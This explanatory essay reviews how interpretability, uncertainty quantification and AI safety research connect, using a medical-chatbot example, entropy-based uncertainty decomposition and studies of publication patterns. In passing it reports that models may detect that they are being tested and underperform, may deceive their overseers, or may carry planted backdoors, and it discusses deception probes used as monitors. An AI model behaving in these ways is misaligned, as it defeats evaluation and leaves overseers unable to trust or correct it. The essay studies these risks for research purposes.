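# Joint research on interpretability, uncertainty quantification and AI safety

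## Three research fields and three kinds of uncertainty

Interpretability, uncertainty quantification and AI safety are three fields of artificial intelligence research. Their main subject is machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, uncertainty quantification of how far people can trust a given result, and AI safety of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Most of these systems are now neural networks, whose developers design the training process but rarely understand the mechanisms that emerge from it.

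A patient asks a medical chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot answers yes. The chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. An interpretability researcher would explain the answer, for instance by mapping which words in the question influenced it most. A specialist in uncertainty quantification would estimate the probability that the answer is correct, say 90%. A safety researcher would test the chatbot on a large set of risky questions and judge whether it is fit for release. The answer, the explanation and the safety judgment can each be wrong, and an error in one may not show up in the others.

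### Two meanings of "safety"

Safety engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and nuclear plants, deals with physical harm from systems that fail. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a US committee, uses "safety" in this sense and treats a learned model as one component of a larger machine. The best image classifier it cites labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but the study gives an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for a safety-critical system with such a component.

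Existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap alone, so engineers design the rest of the system to compensate. They may add radar, which still works when the camera-based recogniser fails. They may also check whether the recogniser can estimate its uncertainty in each case, so that the system relies on it only when the uncertainty is low. The committee therefore lists uncertainty quantification among the qualities that components need. It also lists the ability to trace an error to its cause, which is a task for interpretability.

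The other meaning arose from work on general-purpose models and concerns what a capable model might do, or help people do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers both loss of control and the misuse of models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Much of this work concerns alignment, a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The Singapore agenda also calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may perform below its ability. A highly reliable model can still be unsafe in this sense, for example a chatbot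 that gives accurate instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

Researchers disagree about how the two meanings relate. The National Academies committee describes its subject as a subset of the broader "AI safety" discussion. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to calling alignment safety. She treats alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what the builders want, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may do even while meeting its requirements. In her example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

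Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broad definition of AI safety that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They reject definitions that limit the term to future catastrophes or to engineering methods. Their definition suits a comparison of fields best because it excludes none of them, but it also hides differences in who works with whom. They group calibration and robustness to changes in data with the engineering of reliable components, but present interpretability as a response to a different worry, that observing a model's behaviour may never give enough assurance if the model can deceive. Uncertainty quantification and interpretability therefore tend to contribute to safety by addressing different problems.

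### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers in uncertainty quantification usually start by dividing uncertainty according to its source. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to this division. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates both with a coin. The next toss stays unpredictable however many tosses someone records. The coin may also have a bias of unknown size, which each further toss helps to estimate.

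The patient's question could involve either kind of uncertainty. Suppose the painkiller is safe only for people with healthy kidneys, and she has not mentioned hers. Two patients could type the same words and need opposite answers, and no amount of similar training text would show which of them is asking. If instead one of the drugs is new and rarely appears in the training text, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more text about that drug would reduce it.

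The usual way to put numbers on the division relies on Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p over the possible answers, the entropy H(p) is the sum of −p log₂ p. With two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. A single model supplies only one set of probabilities, which cannot show where the uncertainty comes from. Researchers therefore train several models, called an ensemble, and compare them. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M:

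- total uncertainty = H of the members' average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The difference in the last line measures how much the members disagree. In information theory, it is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which member made the prediction. The table applies the formula to two members choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

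| Member A (safe, unsafe) | Member B (safe, unsafe) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the top row the two predictions average to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone is fairly confident, with an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. When both members answer (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because they agree completely. The right response to disagreement is more training data or a pharmacist's opinion, whereas shared doubt calls for a follow-up question to the patient. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty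 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a team choosing examples for expert labelling by total entropy would spend part of its budget on cases that no label can clarify.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. The members favour opposite answers, but the formula counts almost none of the uncertainty as epistemic because each member is close to undecided. Gillis and Trappenberg report a known criticism, which Wimmer and colleagues raised in 2023, that the measure can stay low when members make vague but different predictions.

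Small ensembles also restrict which uncertainty values are possible. If two members are each completely certain, their total uncertainty can only be 0 bits, when they agree, or 1 bit, when they disagree. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) generalized this in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. They proved for two classes, and conjecture for more, that with N members the aleatoric and epistemic terms constrain each other whenever the aleatoric term is below 1/N bits. They also trained image classifiers of about 4 to 41 million parameters and found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, to roughly 20% in the largest. A low epistemic figure from a few large networks is therefore poor evidence that the training data covered the case.

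Even so, the formula remains the most common choice. The benchmark for the software library *probly* (2026) applies it to ensembles of ten models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces the formula's entropy with variance, citing findings that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data contain appreciable noise.

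The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the modeller's choices. Sokol and colleagues describe a data point far from any training example. If the modeller allows only straight-line boundaries between classes, nearly all plausible boundaries put the point on the same side, and the prediction looks certain. If the modeller also allows curved boundaries, the plausible models disagree and the same point becomes uncertain. Adding information also moves the line. A record of the patient's kidney function, for example, would turn apparent randomness into something a model could learn. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) links the dispute over which uncertainty is reducible to the older dispute between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, because the answer depends on what counts as knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split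 a modelling convention. This seems right, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meaningful only relative to the set of models used to produce it.

### Methods for quantifying uncertainty

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its results. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads retinal scans. If the program is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease do show disease. The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This makes overconfident probabilities less extreme without changing the top answer. Calibration describes a set of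 predictions and does not show whether any one of them is reliable. A program that gave every patient a 10% chance of a disease that 10% of them have would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a doctor. Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in the calibration data, for example because another hospital uses different scanners.

An ensemble consists of copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the reference standard for quality and report that they degrade most gracefully under distribution shift. Training and running five copies takes five times as much computation as one. Agreement doesn't prove much when the copies share a source of error. If all of them learned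 from the same outdated drug guideline, they would give the same wrong answer and the measured disagreement would be zero.

Bayesian methods replace the fixed value of each network weight, a number that training adjusts, with a probability distribution. The modeller starts with a prior distribution over the weights w and updates it with the data D to get a posterior, p(w | D). The prediction for an input x averages over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. When the data leave many settings plausible, those settings disagree and the prediction spreads out. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, which requires roughly twice as many parameters. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly at prediction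 time, switching off random units in each run, and treats the variation between runs as uncertainty. Rudner and Toner point out that these approximations lose the guarantee of accuracy that exact Bayesian inference would provide.

Conformal prediction offers a limited guarantee. It produces a set of answers instead of one. The user scores held-out cases with known answers, giving higher scores to cases where the model assigned the true answer a lower probability. With 99 such cases and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. Whatever the model, the set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time, provided that the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the set could contain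 the true answer much less often for patients with a rare condition and more often for other patients. Rudner and Toner add that users often cannot detect when exchangeability has failed, and it tends to fail in the applications that most need uncertainty estimates.

These methods don't fit chatbots well, because different sentences can mean the same thing. Entropy over wordings would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by sampling several replies to the same question, grouping those that imply each other and computing the entropy over the groups. Asking the chatbot how confident it is takes less computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg judge such self-reports fragile, with calibration that worsens under distribution shift and hostile prompting.

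### Methods for explaining a model

The questions that interpretability researchers ask have changed as models have grown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces early work to models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. With larger networks, researchers began to ask why a model had made one particular decision. Explainable AI (XAI), the older branch of the field, developed largely from that question. Researchers in the newer branch, mechanistic interpretability, study a network's internal computation to learn how it solves a whole class of problems.

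Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on one output. In a simple version, a researcher deletes the words of the patient's question one at a time and records how far the probability of "yes" falls. SHAP, a widely used method, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. These methods define influence differently, so their scores can differ. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a lower dose that turns a "no" into a "yes".

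A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numerical state of its internal units, as input. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs them through the chatbot, records the activations at some layer and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the activations carry information about truth. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and that the model may never use the information. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Probes also find only the concepts that someone thought to look for and could label.

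A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. To find one, they choose a task and a dataset on which the model performs it. They then treat the network as a graph and swap in activations from a contrasting input, one component at a time, keeping the components whose replacement changes the result. They form hypotheses about what each remaining part does and test them. Finally, they check whether the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour (faithfulness), contains nothing superfluous (minimality) and omits nothing important (completeness). Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit can match the network well on average over a dataset but badly on individual inputs. The circuit may also change with the data researchers use to find it.

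### Uncertainty about the answer, the explanation and the verdict

Most methods for quantifying uncertainty estimate the chance that the model's answer is correct, in this case that the painkiller is safe to take with the patient's tablets.

Uncertainty about an explanation concerns the model itself. The attribution map may highlight the names of the two drugs even though the chatbot answered yes because the patient had mentioned that her sister takes the same combination. The answer could still be correct. The third row of the table shows that confidence in the answer does not carry over to the explanation. Both members there give "safe" a probability of 0.9, so the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, yet one member may rely on the drug names and the other on the mention of the sister. Sokol and colleagues find XAI "largely oblivious" to uncertainty of any kind, because its methods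 typically explain only the class label and discard its probability.

Uncertainty about a safety verdict concerns the system in use. Safety engineers set out such verdicts in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI for relying mainly on tests of the finished model. In aerospace, they note, the argument draws on design decisions made throughout development as well as on the fact that a plane did not crash in testing.

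The verdict must also meet an unusually demanding standard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI evaluation, which shows that a system can do something, with safety research, which must show that a system cannot be made to do something. Testing the medical chatbot in 1,000 conversations would probably miss dangerous advice that it gives once in 10,000. If the chatbot recognises the test and behaves better during it, the testers could miss a far more common fault. Both kinds of uncertainty are present here: chance in which questions the testers drew, and ignorance about situations that nobody thought to test.

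A safety verdict must also consider severity, because Khlaaf defines risk as the probability of a hazard combined with how bad it would be. A medical chatbot that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it may still be unfit for release if the other 5% of its answers include fatal advice. A chatbot that refers every patient to a doctor might pass the safety check without answering any questions.

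The three kinds of uncertainty can also affect one another. Suppose the developer uses a probe for deception to build a monitor that watches the chatbot in use. The probe's reading is a claim about the model's internal state, so it has the uncertainty of an explanation. If the developer then cites the monitor in a safety case, the uncertainty of the verdict depends partly on the probe's error rate and on the score chosen to trigger the alarm.

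## Evidence that the fields work apart, and why

Research agendas, researchers' accounts and publication counts suggest that few people combine the three fields, for instance to estimate the error rate of a deception probe for a safety case. But the agendas show only how their writers divide the subject, the accounts are opinions, and the largest counts measure a different split, between AI safety and AI ethics.

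### Two early safety agendas

Technical AI safety included uncertainty from the start, but not interpretability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example throughout. The robot might cause harmful side effects, exploit loopholes in its objective, need more supervision than people can give, explore dangerously, or meet conditions unlike those it was trained in.

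The last of these problems is distribution shift. They wanted a model that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. Some of them had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them fail on noisy ones while still assigning high confidence to their output. They therefore proposed an experiment to train a leading speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions are poor.

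Much of that chapter is statistics. It reviews importance weighting, for example, which uses training data to estimate how well a model will perform elsewhere. Each training example gets the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the input's frequency in training and p\*(x) is its frequency in use. If accented speech makes up 5% of the training recordings and 50% of the recordings in use, each accented recording gets a weight of 10 and each unaccented one about 0.5. If accented speech made up only 0.1% of the training recordings, each accented recording would get a weight of 500, and a handful of recordings would determine the estimate.

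The method also assumes that the relation between recordings and correct transcriptions stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues consider this especially worrying for safety because the system could fail silently. They also discuss ways to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. Such an estimate could be accurate even if the model's predictions were useless, because the correct estimate would then be a high error rate.

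"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives interpretability one line, under the name "Transparency", in a closing list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. This is striking because Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later became one of the best-known researchers in mechanistic interpretability.

Five years later, two of the same authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write a second agenda that came closer to joining the fields. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts calibration in its chapter on monitoring, alongside the search for hidden behaviour in models. It argues that calibration matters because people who supervise a model need to know when to trust it and when to override it. It treats calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge, and suggests teaching models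 to attach confidence to whole paragraphs of their own text.

Hendrycks and colleagues call for tools to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later. They also want to find dangerous capabilities that nobody intended, perhaps by examining a model's weights alone. They propose testing such tools by implanting known flaws in models and checking whether the tools detect them, which would measure the tools' sensitivity. Interpretability is not one of the problems named in the main text, although it is well suited to these tasks. They discuss calibrating a model's own predictions but do not suggest calibrating the verdicts of a tool that inspects the model.

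The 2021 agenda includes both calibration and model inspection, but this does not show that the same people worked on both. In a later post that presents many of the same areas in terms of existential risk, Hendrycks noted that the AI safety community already knew some of them well, such as honest AI, while others were familiar to machine-learning researchers in general. The agenda therefore partly combined topics from two communities.

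### Interpretability and probability in a current agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds outside research through its Alignment Project. Its research agenda, one of the main current ones, lists interpretability and probability as separate areas. *Our priority research areas* says AISI organised the agenda as "discipline-specific questions" because it wants people from many fields to contribute. It advises readers to go straight to the areas that interest them instead of reading in order.

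AISI's *Interpretability* covers four groups of problems: detecting lies, keeping interpretability tools useful on future models, intervening on a model's internal state, and finding situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Several of its questions about lie detectors concern measurement error, though it doesn't use that term. It asks, for instance, whether detectors respond to an intent to deceive or to something that accompanies it, such as the model's idea of what the user believes. It also asks whether detectors get worse when developers train models against them, and whether they carry over from weaker models to more capable ones, a problem known in uncertainty quantification as distribution shift.

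AISI does not put it that way or ask for calibration or error rates. For example, it asks whether several detectors together would outperform a single probe, but not whether disagreement among them could indicate an unreliable verdict.

AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* never mentions interpretability. It covers estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by random sampling. It also covers "scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that would track its uncertainty about statements in ordinary language, so that people could ask what it believes. Other problems concern formal languages in which a model could set out its reasoning and update its uncertainty step by step.

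Despite this division, AISI assigns one problem, "eliciting bad contexts", to both areas. The problem is to determine whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it might act maliciously. The interpretability approach is to look for internal representations linked to such behaviour and for inputs that activate them. The probabilistic approach is to try to extend methods for estimating very small probabilities. AISI lists the two approaches without connecting them, but a joint project could use interpretability methods to find dangerous inputs and probabilistic methods to estimate how often similar inputs would occur in use.

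The areas overlap again on belief. AISI introduces probabilistic methods by asking what AI systems actually believe, and one of its lie detection problems is whether a representation inside a model holds the model's own belief. The lie detection work would read beliefs from the activations of existing models, while the probabilistic work would build models that state their beliefs as probabilities. A team reading beliefs from activations would need a way to check how strong those beliefs are, and the probabilistic work could supply one.

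These omissions are only moderate evidence that the fields work separately. A list of sample problems shows how a funder describes a subject, and researchers may ignore its boundaries. AISI welcomes proposals outside its list and warns readers not to treat the amount of detail it gives on an area as a sign of that area's importance.

### Researchers' accounts of the gap

Complaints about the gap between explanation and uncertainty go back at least to 2021, when Seuss wrote in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* that the two had been "never combined and jointly explored". Seuss coordinated work on explainable learning at a German research centre, where he brought the two groups together. He wanted a system to give its decision, its certainty and its reason in one message. In his example, an emotion recogniser reports that a person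 is sad with 30% certainty because something covers the mouth, and that it would have answered "happy" with 80% certainty if the mouth were uncovered.

Seuss reported no literature search, and his claim was too strong. In 2020 Bykov and colleagues had already used Bayesian neural networks to show how much heat-map explanations vary, and Antorán and colleagues had built a method that identifies which parts of an input make a model uncertain. Even the definition of uncertainty quantification that Seuss quotes, from applied mathematics, includes something similar to feature attribution: sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result responds to changes in its inputs.

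His complaint is more accurate as a description of ordinary practice. Sokol and colleagues made a similar complaint four years later, also about standard methods, even though combined ones existed. The two accounts agree, but neither includes a count, and both come from researchers who argue for the combination and so have a reason to stress how rare it is.

Alignment researchers, by contrast, have openly debated uncertainty quantification, mostly in the form of Bayesian methods. Advocates point to three possible benefits. A Bayesian model might detect and flag unfamiliar inputs. A system that learned a range of possible objectives from human feedback, instead of a single one, would be less likely to pursue a mistaken objective to an extreme. Bayesian methods also tend to need less data, which helps when the data are human judgments.

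Some of the strongest doubts come from people trained in Bayesian machine learning. They argue that the existing approximations work poorly, need too much computation and are years behind the best models. Guarantees about individual parts may not hold for the whole system, which need not behave in a Bayesian way even if every part does. The more basic objection is that uncertainty estimates do little about deception. Some of these researchers expect deception to pose the largest risks, and they consider interpretability better suited to addressing it. One of them suggested that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on Bayesian methods, mainly as a hedge in case progress in deep learning stalls.

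The objections about computing requirements and performance apply to Bayesian neural networks and much less to uncertainty quantification in general. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction work on a trained model and need only held-out data. The objection about deception is harder to answer, but it applies only if the uncertainty is the AI system's own, rather than that of the tools people use to monitor it.

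A doctoral student working on scalable Bayesian deep learning had regarded that work as safety research, but then read the current safety literature and found almost nothing on uncertainty quantification. The few exceptions dealt with whether a model can detect its own uncertainty. The student found nobody studying whether an evaluation tool or monitor can detect when its own verdict is unreliable. This is one person's impression, and the agendas above partly contradict it, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test detectors on implanted flaws and AISI wants estimates of rare failures. But the impression does fit how the two agendas handle calibration, since each either treats it as a property of the model or omits it.

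### Counts of papers, co-authors and citations

The most detailed count of collaboration measures how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They classed authors as "pure" safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group.

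That figure probably overstates the separation, because it seems to leave out every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the links involving safety authors go to other safety authors, and that 68.2% of those involving ethics authors go to other ethics authors. The overall percentage is higher than both, which makes sense if it covers only links between two pure authors. The two group figures would then imply 36 links between the groups and 77 within ethics for every 100 safety–safety links. That puts 177 of 213 links within a group, which gives the overall 83.1%.

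Their measure of distance also partly reflects how scattered ethics research is. Of the pairs that join a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled at random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

None of this shows whether interpretability, uncertainty quantification and safety are separate from one another. The safety keywords include "interpretability" and "explainability", so a paper by an interpretability researcher and an alignment researcher would normally count as a collaboration within safety. They also include "out-of-distribution", but neither list contains "uncertainty" or "calibration", so a paper on calibration would enter the data only if it used another keyword.

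*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) studied the same division through the content of papers instead of co-authorship. It covered 3,555 papers, half from two ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both measures, and only 59 papers scored high on both.

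The 95.4% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scale also gives the lowest score to papers that have no occasion to mention the other field. A technical paper on robot exploration would count as disengaged from ethics, and presumably from most other subjects too. The scores are also uncertain. Agreement between the researchers' labels and the model's was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their labels, so the later figures are not an independent check.

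In their topic analysis, interpretability is among the subjects that ethics and safety share. Both fields use heat maps and counterfactual explanations, although most mechanistic methods remain exclusive to safety. About 20% of the disengaged papers address robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 papers that bridge the fields do. Interpretability therefore connects to more than one research community, whereas robustness, the technical work closest to uncertainty quantification, seems to stay within one.

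In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) began with 5,119 papers on explainable AI and added related work to reach 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. An algorithm sorted the papers into research areas by grouping those that cite one another heavily. For any two areas, the researchers divided the number of citations between them by the number of possible pairs of papers. They then predicted this rate from how similar the papers' text was and how similar the areas' citation patterns were elsewhere. They recorded a knowledge gap if the actual rate was far below the prediction.

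Cunningham and Greene found that current work on explanation makes limited use of its foundations in statistics and psychology, and that the amount varies by topic. The most isolated areas were mostly applications, such as soil emissions, advertising clicks and the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest images. Another was research on clinical prediction models, where researchers routinely check calibration. Its isolation fits the complaint by Seuss and by Sokol and colleagues, but it is only one area of 65 papers, and Cunningham and Greene did not treat uncertainty quantification as a category.

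Other surveys have left uncertainty out of their categories. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped robustness, interpretability and reward learning for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and noted that their list was not exhaustive. For CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, analysts searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a US government risk framework. The terms include interpretability, reliability, robustness and safety, but not uncertainty or calibration. Such surveys can make uncertainty quantification look absent from safety research because nobody searched for it.

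### How to measure the three-way split

None of these studies labels interpretability, uncertainty quantification and safety separately, but together they supply most of the methods for a study that would.

Testing whether researchers study interpretability and uncertainty separately would require a sample of papers from machine learning as a whole. Suppose 10,000 papers include 1,000 on each topic, and the topics are unrelated, so that 100 papers cover both. If researchers collect only papers on at least one of the topics, they get 1,900. Of the 1,000 interpretability papers, 10% cover uncertainty, compared with all of the other 900, which are in the sample only because they cover it. The topics would seem to overlap less often than chance predicts, even though they are unrelated.

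The sample should also include preprints and informal writing. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed safety research, lists its exclusion of preprints and online forums as a limitation, because much safety work appears first or only there. A study confined to conferences might therefore miss joint work by alignment researchers.

Each paper would then receive three scores, one per field, on a scale like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's. A new method for estimating uncertainty should score higher than a passing mention of uncertainty. People would need to label a subset of the papers without seeing the language model's reasons, so that their agreement with the model measured its accuracy.

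Cunningham and Greene's comparison of predicted and actual citations could provide the main result. With 400 interpretability papers and 300 on uncertainty, there are 120,000 possible pairs. If one paper cites the other in 60 of those pairs, the citation rate is 0.05%. If the rate predicted from the similarity of the papers' content is 0.2%, the fields cite each other a quarter as often as expected. Repeating the calculation for interpretability and safety, and for uncertainty and safety, would show which pair of fields falls furthest below its predicted rate.

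Even a large citation gap would mean little without a comparison, because most specialists cite their own field first. Researchers would have to repeat the calculation for pairs of specialties that nobody considers divided, such as computer vision and robotics. Doing this for each year since about 2010 would also show when any gap opened, which is the main evidence missing from the debate about causes.

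### Proposed causes

AISI's funding agenda, the most recent example of the division, separates interpretability from probabilistic methods. The written explanation is that AISI wanted specialists to find familiar questions quickly. This arrangement may help keep the fields apart by directing applicants to their own sections, but it cannot explain a separation that Seuss was already describing in 2021.

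Statements from some researchers also suggest that the fields work apart because they mean different things by "safety". Hendrycks has explained that he and his colleagues wrote the 2021 agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* also warns that presenting safety as a matter of existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it from other angles. The doctoral student's experience is an example, since safety in that case had meant a model that recognises its own uncertainty. The Bayesian researchers who turned away from uncertainty quantification similarly said that they cared most about deception and did not think uncertainty estimates would solve it. These statements document why particular people chose their audience or research topic. The same reasons plausibly shaped whole fields, but that is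 an inference.

The fields also have different origins. Cunningham and Greene trace explainable AI to psychology, statistics and computer science, and the definition that Seuss quotes places uncertainty quantification in applied mathematics. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers concerned with superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom, and to the effective altruism movement. The idea that these origins caused the separation is conjecture, and the 2016 agenda counts against it. The agenda draws on concerns from that philosophical tradition, yet it has a chapter full of statistics and econometrics. Since researchers were already crossing the boundary then, something else must explain why more did not follow.

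Under official definitions of explainable AI, including that of the US defence research agency DARPA, explanations should help people trust a system appropriately. Seuss wonders whether researchers therefore saw less need to measure reliability separately, but he gives no evidence beyond the definitions.

The fields may also work separately because they study different things: uncertainty quantification mostly studies a model's answers, interpretability its internal workings, and safety its behaviour in use. No study has tested this explanation. AISI's agenda suggests that it is incomplete, because the same problem of eliciting bad contexts appears in two areas, yet AISI does not describe it as joint work.

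Finally, the shift to language models may have made uncertainty less central to safety research. The 2016 agenda dealt with speech recognisers, classifiers and robots. Calibration is easier to define for a classifier than for free text, where Hendrycks and colleagues still treated it as an unsolved problem in 2021. AISI's interpretability questions are largely about language models that might lie, and reading a model's internal state seems to address that danger directly. The timing fits, but the systems and the main worry changed together, so we cannot tell from the agendas which change mattered. Yearly citation counts could help to separate the two. If language models were responsible, the gap between uncertainty quantification and safety should have widened after about 2020 in research on text, and much less in research on medical images or robots.

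## Theory: explanations as statistical estimates

Some interpretability researchers have begun to apply statistical theory to explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation of a neural network is an estimate and should meet the same standards as any other estimate.

Their argument starts with the data a researcher collects by running the network on some inputs, perhaps changing some of its internal values, and recording the activations and outputs. A method then turns this finite set of records into a circuit, a probe or a heat map. The method is a statistical estimator, like a formula that estimates national opinion from a sample of voters.

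Treating an explanation as a statistical estimate creates three requirements. A different sample of inputs might have produced a different explanation, so the researcher should report an error estimate. The method might return an explanation even when there is nothing to find, so the researcher should also try it on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism. Several explanations might fit the records equally well, so the researcher should check identifiability, which is whether enough evidence of the same kind could single out one explanation.

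An explanation of a network's behaviour is an estimate because researchers have to infer which much simpler description accounts for that behaviour across a whole range of inputs. This uncertainty remains even though developers know every weight in the network and can rerun it at will.

### The salmon and the untrained network

The paper's title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal in small cubes of space called voxels. For each of 8,064 voxels, the team tested whether the signal was stronger while a photograph was displayed than during rest.

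Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Bennett and colleagues reported in the journal version that only 193 of 260 comparable studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made such a correction.

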